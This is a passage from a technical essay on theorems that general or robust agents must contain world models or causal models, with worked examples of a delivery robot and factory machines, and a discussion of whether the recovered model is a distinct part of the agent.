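An action has at most five possible outcomes, so their probabilities average at least 0.2. An error of 0.155 is therefore large, while a model with an error of 0.031 is fairly good.

Every group of agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, and as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts. Richens and colleagues conclude that low average regret on long goals can be enough to recover an accurate model.

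However, according to the paper's appendix, each of these agents fitted an explicit model of the environment to its training data and used it to plan. When an agent had to choose between *n* successes in a row and *m* failures in a row, it used its model to calculate which was more likely. The method then inferred the probabilities from these choices, without access to the agent's model.

The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that the experimenters built into the agent. It provides no evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one. To test that, we would need to apply the method to a *model-free* agent, which learns a policy directly from experience.

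The design also helps to explain why the method worked on agents that broke the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if we measure an agent's success by its own model instead of the real environment. The method then recovers that model, including its mistakes. The agents in the experiment planned well by their own models, so they met this alternative assumption even when they failed in the real environment.

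Much of the error that remained at large depths was probably in the agents' own models. With 10,000 training steps, increasing the maximum depth from 100 to 600 reduced the average error only from 0.032 to 0.031. At a depth of 600, using twenty times as much training data reduced the average error by a factor of five, which is close to the factor of √20, or about 4.5, expected for ordinary sampling error.

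A failure rate close to 1 on some goals can also result from a small error that makes little practical difference. Suppose *P* is 0.5 and an agent estimates it as 0.55. If the agent has to choose between 600 successes in a row and 450 failures in a row, it will choose the successes, because its estimate makes them more likely. The failures are actually 2¹⁵⁰ times as likely, so the agent's failure rate is almost exactly 1. Yet its estimate was off by only 0.05, and no agent has a realistic chance of achieving either goal.

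### Agents that randomise or can't see the state

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without this limit, the delivery robot could choose between the lamp and the horn by tossing a coin and would qualify without knowing anything about *P*. It would win half the time whatever *P* was, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent.

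Below that limit, the agent has to favour the more likely option whenever the two probabilities differ enough, and the observer looks for the point where the agent's preference changes. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than for agents that don't randomise. With a *P* of 0.5, a δ of 0.2 and 2,500 tries, the error is at most about 0.015, compared with 0.011 in the original theorem.

Cifuentes also shows that the same guarantee holds when the agent sees the state imperfectly or not at all. A blind robot can't find its way to the junction, but the goals have no deadline, so if it moves at random it will eventually have gone left there ten times, reaching the north depot with probability *P* each time. The robot needs knowledge only for its opening bet, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out.

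The result shows how narrow the proof's goals are, because they don't require the agent to navigate well. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for taking too long. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state. If every state looked the same and the goals concerned only what the agent observed, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

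In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (2026), Goyal and Yadav prove that an agent that is optimal on a sufficiently rich class of goals must encode a model that predicts what it will observe next. They aim to recover this model instead of a model of the hidden states. Repeating a test is harder in this setting because what the agent should expect depends on everything it has seen so far. They therefore assume that the environment can restart, so the agent can begin again until the same history recurs.

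An exact repeat can take many restarts. A history of ten observations, each with a probability of 1/2, recurs once in 1,024 restarts on average. Goyal and Yadav show that returning to approximately the same posterior over the hidden states is enough. This reduces the number of attempts exponentially but adds a small, bounded error. Restarts are routine in games and simulations but rare for agents working in the real world.

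### Simpler goals and average performance

The robot's choice between the lamp and the horn is easy to describe in words, but the formal goal lists every acceptable sequence of arrivals and misses. There are 1,024 such sequences for ten tries and more than 33 million for 25. An agent that handles all goals of this complexity is very general, so Cifuentes also proves a version of the result that uses goals with only two alternatives.

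At our junction, we could ask the robot to choose between missing the north depot *r* times in a row and reaching it ten times in a row. Ten arrivals have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Two misses have a probability of 0.09 and three have 0.027, so a perfect robot chooses two misses over ten arrivals, but chooses ten arrivals over three misses. An observer can conclude from these choices that *P* is between about 0.698 and 0.755. For perfect agents, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log *n*/*n* as the number of tries, *n*, grows. Cifuentes proves the same rate for imperfect agents with a δ below 1/2.

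Even a perfect agent almost never achieves the long versions of these simpler goals. The chance of reaching the north depot a hundred times in a row is about 3 in 10¹⁶. An agent could choose badly between such goals with no measurable effect on its results, so training could not practically correct it. The original goals are more complicated, but the better option always succeeds at least half the time.

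Another way to relax the theorem is to require low regret on average instead of on every goal. Nayebi proves that the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most a constant times the agent's average regret across all the either-or goals, plus terms that vanish as the number of tries grows. His result also covers agents that randomise, and allows an agent to fail completely on some goals.

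But an agent's average regret can be low even if it has learned nothing. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to one, so they average 0.05. An agent that always bets on "at most *k*" is wrong for roughly a fraction *P* of the values of *k* when the transition has probability *P*. Its average regret is therefore about 0.05, and in a world with 1,000 states it would be about 0.001. A low average is evidence of knowledge only if it is well below one divided by the number of states. In his results on partial observation, Nayebi excludes agents that always give the same answer by requiring that each answer is clearly right in a reasonable share of cases.

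### How much competence is realistic?

Richens and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a realistic agent to perform optimally on every composite goal, so they allow for failures and a limited depth. The guarantee is still sensitive to small failure rates. Suppose a robot always makes the right opening bet but fails one sub-goal in a thousand. At a depth of 51, it succeeds about 95% as often as a perfect agent, and the formula allows an error of 0.10 when *P* is 0.5. At a depth of about 1,000, it succeeds 37% as often and the allowed error falls to 0.04. At a depth of 5,001, it succeeds less than 1% as often and the allowed error rises to 0.12. The opening bets would still reveal *P*, but we could no longer infer from the robot's success rate that they do.

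The worst-case standard is also a problem. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no general agent can realistically know its whole world, and that one poorly learned transition can dominate a worst-case guarantee even if it hardly matters to most of what the agent does. If the delivery robot has never learned what happens in one disused alley, it has a high failure rate on goals involving that alley, so its δ is high for the whole city.

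However, the proof recovers each probability from goals about that transition alone, so failures in the alley don't affect what we can infer about the junction. We can therefore infer part of the transition function from an agent that is competent only at some goals. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that perform well over a distribution of tasks. The result concerns *affordances*, roughly the actions that a situation makes available for a purpose. If an agent's tasks require planning many steps ahead with certain actions, its policy encodes an accurate partial model of what those actions do.

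The theorem also requires the agent to bet before it has ever gone left. If the robot could try the junction a few times before choosing between the lamp and the horn, it could estimate *P* from those tries and wouldn't need to know it in advance. This is close to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues reply that an agent sometimes gets no second attempt, perhaps because failure would kill it. They accept that agents will need to learn as they go in domains too complex to model beforehand.

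In the version of *General agents need world models* published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) conclude that any agent that can generalise to multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model. The paper's lay summary overstates this result by claiming that there is "no capability without understanding". The delivery robot served its first client perfectly with a model that swapped the two depots, and the theorem exempts agents that are perfect at immediate goals. The theorem rules out an agent that succeeds at long goals about every part of its environment while its choices carry no accurate information about how that environment works. Someone who agrees with Brooks can accept this and reply that useful agents rarely need to be so general.

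## Does robustness to changed conditions require a causal model?

An agent with only one goal can still be general in another way, by pursuing that goal well when its environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that if such an agent copes with a wide enough range of changes, an observer can work out from its choices which things in the environment cause which, and with what probabilities. The theorem about general agents, published a year later, varies the goal and keeps the conditions fixed.

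### Causes and interventions

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. A *causal model* adds the probability of each variable's values, given the values of its direct causes. In the original factory, faults make machines rattle, so the arrow runs from fault to rattle. The model needs three numbers: 10% of machines are faulty, 80% of faulty machines rattle, and 5% of machines without faults rattle.

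We could also draw the arrow the wrong way round, from rattle to fault. The model's three numbers would then be the 12.5% of machines that rattle, the 64% of rattling machines that are faulty, and the 2.3% of quiet machines that are faulty. This model gives every combination of fault and rattle the same probability as the correct model, so we could not learn which model was right just by watching the machines, however long we watched.

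The two models make different predictions about *interventions*, which are changes that someone makes to a system from outside. If the owner muffles every machine, the correct model implies that 10% of them are still faulty. The wrong model implies that the fault rate falls to 2.3%, because it treats silence as preventing faults.

Richens and Everitt treat a change in conditions as an intervention on the environment. They use *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with one that depends only on the old value. For example, an intervention could fix the variable at one value, add a constant to it, or swap "yes" and "no". They also allow mixtures of interventions, which pick one at random. They exclude interventions that make one variable depend on another, because these make sense only for some graphs; for example, an intervention can't make faults depend on rattles if rattles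 already depend on faults.

### What the theorems claim

In Richens and Everitt's setup, the agent knows which intervention has happened, observes some of the variables and chooses an action. It can't retrain under the new conditions. The first theorem shows that if the agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all direct and indirect causes of its utility, including variables that matter only because they inform its decision.

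The second theorem allows some regret, measured here as the shortfall in expected utility. The observer can then recover an approximate model, and when regret is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it. Conversely, by a third theorem, anyone with the correct causal model can work out an optimal policy for any intervention, and for any goal that concerns the model's variables. If the model is slightly inaccurate, the resulting policies have small regret.

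The first two theorems require that the best policy depends on the conditions. Otherwise an agent could be perfectly robust without knowing anything, like the regulator that leaves the cellar's heating alone. The theorems also hold only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average.

Earlier work on transferring knowledge between environments showed what causal knowledge an agent needs if its assumptions about the world are all causal. But neural networks can exploit other regularities, which might have been enough for transfer without that causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained, so their result applies to neural networks too.

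### How a switch reveals a probability

Suppose a proportion *p* of the machines in a run-down factory is faulty, and let *X* be 1 for a faulty machine and 0 for a sound one. The reward for repairing a machine is +1 if *X* = 1 and −1 if *X* = 0, and the reward for leaving it alone is 0. The agent has to decide whether to repair a machine without inspecting it.

The owner now replaces a randomly chosen proportion *q* of the machines with new ones that certainly work. This forces *X* to 0 with probability *q*. The agent knows *q* but not which machines are new, so the probability of a fault is (1 − *q*)*p* and a repair is worth

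2(1 − *q*)*p* − 1

on average. This is positive as long as *q* is below (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*). If a perfect agent repairs machines until *q* reaches 0.375 and then stops, *p* must be 0.8, because 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. If *p* is below 1/2, the agent doesn't repair machines even when *q* is 0. The observer can then have the owner bring in machines that are certainly faulty, and watch for the point where the agent starts repairing.

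The nine repair contracts revealed *p* in a similar way, except that they moved the repair threshold past a fixed probability, while the owner moves the probability past a fixed threshold.

An agent with a regret of up to δ can switch too early or too late, as long as its average loss from these mistakes is no more than δ. The observer's estimate then lies between *p*/(1 + δ) and *p*/(1 − δ). If *p* is 0.8, this range is 0.74 to 0.87 when δ is 0.08, and 0.794 to 0.806 when δ is 0.008. Reducing δ to a tenth therefore reduces the maximum error to about a tenth.

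The observer also has to know the payoffs, as the theorems assume. Suppose a useful repair gains three times as much as a needless one loses. The agent should then repair whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.25, and a switch at *q* = 0.375 would mean that *p* is 0.4 instead of 0.8. But in this example, changed conditions can also reveal the payoffs. The owner could fill the factory with machines whose condition everyone knows, and gradually raise the proportion of faulty ones. The proportion at which the agent starts repairing is its threshold, whatever it believes about the old machines. Varied conditions can therefore help separate an agent's beliefs from its values, as contracts with stated stakes did.

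### Working upstream

Now suppose that faults depend on temperature, and that 80% of hot machines are faulty, compared with 60% of cool ones. A perfect agent stops repairing at *q* = 0.375 if the owner makes every machine run hot, and at about 0.167 if the owner cools them all. Because the switching point moves, the observer can conclude that temperature influences faults. Holding all the other variables fixed shows that the influence is direct. Muffling the machines doesn't move the switching point, so rattles don't cause faults.

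The observer can next work out the proportion *r* of machines that normally run hot. Suppose that, with the temperature left alone, the agent stops at *q* = 0.242, which means that 66% of the machines are faulty. Since the fault rate is 0.6 + 0.2*r*, *r* must be 0.3. The observer can then test possible influences on temperature. For example, they can force the ventilation on or off and check whether *r* changes. They can repeat this for the causes of each cause they find, until no causes remain.

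A regret of 0.01 allows an error of about 0.007 in the overall fault rate, and this error grows when the observer calculates *r*. The calculation divides by 0.2, the effect of temperature on faults, so the error in *r* can reach about 0.03 even if the other numbers are exact. The weaker a link is, the less the observer can learn about what is upstream of it. The observer may miss a link whose effect is small compared with the regret. Richens and Everitt's method leaves such links out, so the graph it recovers may lack real arrows but contains no false ones.

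If the agent can hear the machines, the observer can also learn how often faults cause rattles. Suppose some of the machines are faulty, and the rest are sound but rigged to always rattle. When a perfect agent hears a rattle, it should repair the machine if it is more likely to be faulty than sound. If 80% of faulty machines rattle, this is the case when more than 5/9 of the machines are faulty. An observer who sees the agent start repairing rattling machines at 5/9 can therefore work out that 80% of faulty machines rattle.

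### The simulations

Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other, and an agent that chose between two actions. The task was to use only the agent's choices under various interventions to infer which variable caused the other and the probability of each combination of their values.

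The method did well even with agents that were far from optimal. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the method found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. As regret increased, the errors appeared to grow less than proportionally.

However, the simulations did not use trained agents. A program calculated the best action from the true environment, and chose between the two actions at random whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. Like the later experiment on long goals, the simulations therefore test only whether an observer can extract knowledge that an agent already has.

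### How robust does the agent have to be?

The theorems require low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* objects that this class of changes is very broad, because a mixture can give the variables any probabilities. The proof also requires the agent to do well when the observer hides some of what the agent normally sees.

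A real agent usually faces a much narrower range of changes. If the owner of the run-down factory never replaces more than a tenth of the machines, a perfect agent with a *p* of 0.8 always repairs. An observer then learns only that *p* is at least 0.56. If the owner also never changes the temperature, the agent doesn't need to know that temperature matters. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

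Another objection is that the theorems assume the agent knows exactly which intervention has happened. This assumption can be realistic, as in Richens and Everitt's example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To choose well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. But *An Illustrated Summary* points out that real agents usually have to detect changes with their senses. The agent in the theorems effectively has an extra sense organ, located outside the world, that detects the changes.

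Richens and Everitt reply that coping with a change is harder for an agent that doesn't know what the change is. An agent that copes without this information would do equally well if it received the information and ignored it, so the theorems apply to that agent too.

The reply is correct, but an agent without this information may be unable to meet the theorems' standard. Suppose the agent in the run-down factory has no information about *q*. It has to behave the same way when *q* is 0 and a repair is worth 0.6 as when *q* is 1 and a repair loses 1. It minimizes its worst-case regret by repairing 37.5% of the time, which gives a regret of 0.375 in both cases. No agent without information about *q* can guarantee a lower regret, however much it knows about causes, so we can learn little from the theorems about agents in this position.

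Clues may not reveal how conditions have changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that now comes up heads three times in four. Someone might be turning half the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half the original heads into tails. The results look the same either way. Similarly, rattles could become rarer in the factory because the owner has replaced faulty machines or because he has muffled them, but only replacing them makes repairs less worthwhile.

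Ceriscioli and Mohan propose that the agent track the probability of each combination of state and change, and update these probabilities as it observes more. They prove that a standard family of planning methods still works with such beliefs. But their agent starts with a causal model and a set of possible changes, so the proposal shows how to use a causal model but not how an agent might acquire one.

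The agent's training experience must also contain enough information to identify the causes. Without further assumptions, an agent that has only watched machines rattle and fail can't know whether muffling them would prevent faults. Richens and Everitt conclude that no training method can guarantee robustness in such a case. They say that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't ensure that it will.

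### When actions change the environment

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's action doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This fits diagnosis and classification, where the decision doesn't change the facts. It excludes most robotics and game-playing tasks, where actions earn rewards by changing the environment. Researchers call these tasks *mediated*, because the action affects utility through the environment. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption mainly simplified their proofs.

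*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents that adapt to such changes must have learned a causal model, in mediated tasks too. It also applies the result to multi-step tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

A shorter paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), applies the method to a small example. The agent's decision influences *X*, and *X* influences *Y*. The example's numbers are consistent with an agent that is rewarded when its decision matches *Y*. The observer forces *X* to 0, so that the decision no longer affects it, and then forces *Y* to 1 in a growing proportion of cases. The agent switches from choosing 0 to choosing 1 when that proportion reaches 2/7. At that point *Y* must be 0 half the time, so it is 0 in 70% of the cases where the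 observer doesn't force it. When the observer forces *X* to 1 instead, the method gives 10%, which shows that *X* influences *Y*.

The algorithm in this shorter paper requires an optimal agent and an observer who already knows which variables are directly connected to the decision. It also doesn't recover the probabilities of the variables that the decision directly affects. In the example, it finds how *X* influences *Y* but not how the agent's decision influences *X*. The immediate effects of actions are central to any model used for planning, and the theorem about general agents does recover them.

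### An accurate model of what matters to one goal

In the first factory example, an agent with one contract could hold almost any belief about *p* without losing reward. Changing the conditions rules out many of those beliefs. Suppose the agent in the run-down factory puts *p* at 0.9 when it is 0.8. It keeps repairing machines until *q* reaches 0.444, where each repair loses about 0.11 on average. Training that included those conditions would penalise the mistake, even though the agent's goal never changed.

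But the goal still determines which variables the recovered model covers. Faults might also delay customers' orders. If the delays don't affect the agent's pay and it doesn't use them as evidence of faults, it can be perfectly robust without knowing anything about them. An observer then couldn't use the agent's choices to plan for a new goal of delivering orders on time. A robust agent's choices reflect accurate information about the variables that bear on its goal, but the agent can be ignorant or wrong about everything else. Robustness also doesn't establish that the agent stores the accurate information as a separate model.

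### New conditions compared with new goals

The delivery robot's second client exposed the error in a model that swapped the two depots, but a flood could also expose it. Suppose the north depot floods and any parcel that reaches it is lost. Going left is now worth 1 and going right is worth 5, as under the second client, but a robot with the swapped model still goes left.

Richens and Everitt conclude from their theorems that an observer who knows an agent's optimal policies for one goal under all the changes in conditions can work out the optimal policies for other goals. Those other goals must concern variables upstream of the original goal, so this would not help with delayed orders.

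The reverse does not hold, and two variables are enough to show why. Suppose the agent can't affect faults or rattles, and it receives many different goals that depend on them in ordinary conditions. One contract pays for repairing faulty machines, another for finding sound machines that rattle, and so on. To succeed at all of them, the agent needs only the probability of each combination:

| | Rattles | Quiet |
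|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Sound | 0.045 | 0.855 |

Both the correct model and the one with the arrow reversed give this table. An agent with the wrong model therefore performs perfectly under every contract, and adding more contracts will not expose its mistake.

Now the owner muffles all the machines, and the contract makes a repair worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 0.05. The agent with the correct model still estimates that probability at 0.1 and repairs the machines, while the agent with the wrong model estimates it at 0.023 and repairs none. This illustrates the argument by Richens and colleagues that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

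The example works only if the agent can't muffle machines itself. If it could, the transition function would include the results of muffling, and goals that involved muffling could reveal whether the agent knew them. So the extra knowledge an agent needs for varied conditions is about outside changes that its own actions can't produce.

So training on many goals can't substitute for training in varied environments. An agent could practise thousands of goals in one unchanging factory and still not know what would happen if the owner changed something.

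### Do causal models adapt faster?

The theorems concern agents that cope with a change immediately. An agent that can learn under the new conditions doesn't need to know everything in advance, but a causal model might help it learn faster. Yoshua Bengio and others conjectured in 2020 that the correct causal model adapts fastest, according to *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021).

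The original factory shows why. If the fault rate rises from 10% to 30%, only that number has to change in the correct model, because faulty and sound machines each rattle as often as before. In the model with the arrow reversed, all three numbers have to change. The proportion of machines that rattle rises from 12.5% to 27.5%, the fault rate among rattling machines from 64% to 87%, and the fault rate among quiet machines from 2.3% to 8.3%.

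Le Priol and colleagues tested the conjecture on pairs of variables, one of which caused the other. They started with two models that fitted the original data perfectly, one with the correct causal direction and one with it reversed. After an intervention, both models learned from new data by gradient descent. Le Priol and colleagues argue that the speed of learning depends mainly on how far the model's parameters have to move, not on how many have to change.

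When the intervention changed the cause, the correct model had a large advantage. The squared distance that the reversed model's parameters had to move was at least *K* times that of the correct model, where *K* is the number of possible values for each variable. When the intervention gave the effect a new distribution that no longer depended on the cause, the reversed model's parameters sometimes had less far to move.

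They confirmed this in simulations with 20 values per variable and 100 random cases per setting. In one set of environments, the correct model learned much faster after changes to the cause, and the reversed model learned faster after changes to the effect. When both kinds of change were equally common, the correct model was still faster on average. In another set, where each cause tended to produce only a few of the possible effects, the correct model learned only slightly faster after changes to the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after changes to the effect.

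These models learned to predict data rather than to act, and each involved only two variables. The results suggest that repeated changes can favour a causal model during learning, but only if enough of the changes affect causes. An agent might adapt faster with a model that reverses cause and effect if most changes in its environment were to effects, as in a factory that kept fitting new mufflers.

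## Do the theorems show a separate world model inside the agent?

The theorems about general and robust agents show that an observer can work out a model from an agent's choices. Neither theorem describes the agent's internal structure. The illustrated summary of Richens and Everitt's paper therefore objects to the words "world model" in the paper's title. On this view, an agent has a world model if it consults a distinct part of itself that stands for the world, which is a claim about structure, while the theorem is only about behaviour.

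The observer chooses the variables in the reconstructed model. In the run-down factory, the observer experimented with temperature, so the graph had an arrow from temperature to faults. The agent might contain nothing that corresponds to temperature, only a list of what to do under each intervention.

The theorems about utility have a similar gap. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but prefers that chance to a sure $30. If we set the utility of $100 at 1 and of nothing at 0, the utility of $40 must be above 0.5 and that of $30 below it. With enough choices we could work out a whole utility function, even if the agent was just following a printed list of which offers to accept.

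The difference matters for predicting what an agent will do in new situations. *Behavior versus structure* points out that agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure would. Similarly, we can predict an agent's choices under a goal that nobody has tried if we know that it consults the same estimate whatever its goal, but not if we know only that its past choices were good.

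### A table of policies

At the junction, going left takes the delivery robot north with probability 0.7. With 25 tries, there are 26 goals that ask the robot to bet on "at most *k*" or "more than *k*" arrivals, one for each *k* from 0 to 25. We could train a separate network for each goal and add a switch that runs the right network for the goal the robot receives. Each network would learn whether to start with the lamp or the horn, and how to keep returning to the junction and going left. If training worked perfectly, the 18 networks for *k* from 0 to 17 would start with the horn and the other eight with the lamp. We could do the same for all 52,000 goals in the world with 20 states and 5 actions.

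The theorem about general agents applies to this table of policies. An observer sees the robot switch to the lamp at 18, divides by 25, and estimates the probability at 0.72. But no network stores that number. For the bet, each one needs only one bit, for lamp or horn. We could delete any network without affecting the others. The proof still holds because Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about an agent's training or architecture.

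If we move the robot to a city where the probability is 0.5, the networks for *k* from 13 to 17 make the wrong bet. At *k* = 17, the horn now wins only 2% of the time and the lamp 98%. So, as the theorem implies, a table that works well in the first city must still contain accurate information about that city. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning such a policy is informationally equivalent to learning an accurate world model. If a world is too complicated for an agent to learn how it works through training, training can't produce a good table for it either.

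*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures this kind of information for a single goal. It finds that, for any reward that isn't constant, an optimal policy contains *n* log *m* bits about the environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. The paper deliberately uses a measure that ignores how the agent is built, so a lookup table and a planner that follow the same policy contain the same amount of information.

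However, the observer can use the table's information for goals the table does not cover. Suppose a new goal offers a bet on whether the robot will reach the north depot three times in a row. The true probability is 0.34, so the right choice is to bet against this. The observer's estimate of 0.72 for one attempt gives 0.37 for three, which leads to the same bet. The table has no network for this goal, so it cannot use the information to choose a bet.

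The philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between kinds of animal cognition, which Spurrett explains in *The Natural History of Desire*, helps here. *Detection systems* go directly from a cue to a response. Belief-like states track the environment through more than one cue and have *response breadth*, meaning they can lead to a wide range of behaviours. A *decoupled representation* carries information about the world without being tied to any particular behaviour.

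The table as a whole has response breadth, since it serves 26 goals, but none of its networks does. A separate world model requires one internal state that affects choices under many goals. If the robot had a shared estimate, changing it from 0.7 to 0.5 would change its bets for every *k* from 13 to 17. Getting the same result with the table would require changing five networks.

Sterelny also proposed an explanation of how decoupled representations evolve. In what he calls a transparent environment, animals can directly detect the facts that matter, so detection systems are enough. Similarly, if every faulty machine had a red warning light, a repair agent could manage with habits triggered by the light. In other environments, selection can favour decoupled representations. This is an argument about evolution, not a theorem, and Christensen disputes some of its major claims in *The decoupled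 representation theory of the evolution of cognition*. We can still distinguish detection systems from decoupled representations without accepting Sterelny's explanation of how they evolved.

### What the theorem's authors mean by a model

By Richens and colleagues' standard, the table has learned a world model. If a procedure can recover an approximate transition function from an agent's policy, they take this as proof that the agent has learned that function. They point out that researchers who study the insides of neural networks also rely on recovery procedures. Those procedures usually use a network's *activations*, the internal signals it produces as it runs. A procedure that needs only the agent's choices also works when the agent's internals are secret.

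Richens and colleagues also distinguish their result from theorems about utility. Those theorems can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, so they don't show that the agent has learned anything. Richens and colleagues' theorem recovers the environment's real probabilities, and only from agents that perform well. This answers the worry that the observer has invented the model, but it doesn't show that the model is a distinct part of the agent, because the observer still has to compare the 26 bets and calculate the probability.

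They state this limit explicitly and decline to make deeper claims about what an agent knows. They add that their method can miss knowledge an agent has. Suppose a robot stores the correct probability of 0.7, but a fault in its planning makes it always start with the lamp. The method would estimate the probability at about 0. So passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a separate model.

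One version of the theorem measures success by the agent's own model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, so it doesn't show that the agent has one. If we applied it to the table, we would conclude that the table "believes" the probability is about 0.72. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt similarly define an agent's subjective causal model as one that describes its choices in different scenarios. Virgo and colleagues go further and treat a model as part of a stance that an observer can choose to take toward a system. They add that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make the stance possible are real.

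One way to test whether an agent has a shared estimate is to change the estimate and see how the agent behaves. Researchers do this with neural networks, for example by altering a network's representation of the position in a board game and checking whether it plays as if the position had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this test can be circular. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, assuming that the agent will adapt its behaviour sensibly to such changes is close to assuming that it has a causal world model.

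The warning is fair if researchers assume the agent will adapt, but they can test this with an experiment. If a robot relies on a single estimate and we change it from 0.7 to 0.5, we can predict five changes in its bets. The prediction fails if the robot uses a table with a separate network for each bet, because changing one network affects only one bet.

Probes create another difficulty, which is harder to avoid. A *probe* is a small model that researchers often train to read some feature from a network's activations. Richens and colleagues note that it can then be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together. A probe with access to all 26 networks could learn to count the ones that start with the horn and divide by 25. It would output 0.72 even though the robot never calculates that number.

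### Competence and training

The theorems also leave open whether training will produce a competent agent. Richens and colleagues write that an agent cannot be trained to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model. That could be true even if training on many goals usually failed, either because it found no good policy or because it found one that works for only some of the goals. In their experiment, even agents that planned with an explicit model failed completely at some goals.

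The theorem can also be a reason to expect an agent to fail. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent's ability to generalise is limited by how well it can learn how the world works. If a domain is too complex to learn, there is no guarantee that an agent will succeed at long goals, however many goals we train it on.

The theorems do suggest how world models might emerge. An agent can't achieve low regret on varied tasks without accurate information about the environment, so training that reduces regret enough must give the agent that information. This argument is plausible but applies only to training that succeeds. Nayebi's results about regret approaching zero have a similar limitation, because they require policies with ever lower regret to exist but don't require any training run to pass through them.

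Successful training could also produce the table. A robot that uses the table earns the same reward on the trained goals as one with a shared estimate, so reward on those goals doesn't favor either design. We need another premise to conclude that the agent has a shared part.

### Limited memory

One such premise is that the agent has little memory. Wentworth showed that if an agent learns its goal only after gathering its evidence, the smallest memory that allows perfect play has one value for each posterior. Nayebi's main results don't require the smallest memory, but he does assume that the agent acts on a single memory that doesn't depend on its goal.

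Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, which studies agents that have to work out for themselves which environment they are in. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a bridge, where it can see whether the river is in flood, and then reaches a junction that looks the same in all weather. Under the first client, going left is better by 2 on a dry day, but going right is better by 4 in a flood, when parcels sent to the north depot are lost. The robot must therefore remember what it saw at the bridge.

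Yamin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the robot's memory must distinguish floods from dry days. Suppose the two are equally common, the robot always reaches the junction two steps after it starts, and each step of delay reduces the value of rewards by 10%. If the robot's expected reward is within 0.08 of the best possible in both cases, someone reading its memory at the junction could tell them apart at least 95% of the time. But this doesn't show whether the memory records "flood" or only "turn right".

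The table satisfies the assumption of a single memory. If each of the 26 networks stores its own notes, we can call all the notes together the robot's memory. The robot's choices then depend only on this memory and its current goal, as the assumption requires. We have to limit the size of the memory to force the networks to use the same notes, and even the smallest memory might hold a list of plans instead of probabilities.

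Yamin and colleagues also have a result about the transition function, but it needs a much stronger premise. They assume that the memory contains enough information to predict the value of each action under a set of test goals. One test goal might give a reward of 1 if the robot's next stop is the north depot and 0 otherwise. The value of going left is then the probability that going left leads to that depot, so any memory that contains the value also contains the probability. The premise nearly assumes the conclusion, and low regret on ordinary goals doesn't guarantee that the premise holds.

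Nayebi also claims a result he calls *informational modularity*. If an agent's tests fall into separate groups, such as questions about faults and questions about temperature, low regret requires its memory to keep the distinctions that each group tests. The memory need not have a separate part for each group. For example, it could store a single number from 1 to 4, with the numbers assigned in any order to the four combinations of faulty or sound and hot or cool. This would keep every distinction, but no part of the memory would represent temperature alone.

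### A cost for complexity

A limit on the size of the whole agent is more promising, because a table grows with every goal we add. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how long a program must be to store a table of inputs and outputs. If the table has *M* entries, all different, even the most efficient code needs an average of log₂ *M* bits for each. A table of 71 inputs and 71 outputs has 142 entries and needs about 1,015 bits, so a 1,000-bit program that gives the right output for all 71 inputs can't be a table.

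By this measure, a table that lists the right first action for each of the 52,000 goals needs over 900,000 bits. But the robot can instead store, for each of the 2,000 transitions, the value of *k* at which it should switch from the horn to the lamp. This takes about 10,000 bits, plus a short rule that compares the goal's *k* with the stored value. Dividing the stored values by 25 gives an approximate transition function. In this case, compressing the table turns it into a world model that the robot uses across goals.

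The proof shows only that a sufficiently short program isn't a pure table, so it supports a shared model less strongly than this example suggests. Readers commenting on the post raised the possibility of hybrids, which do some calculation and then look up the rest. The compressed program is itself a hybrid. It shares its estimates across values of *k*, but it could still use separate tables for other kinds of goal.

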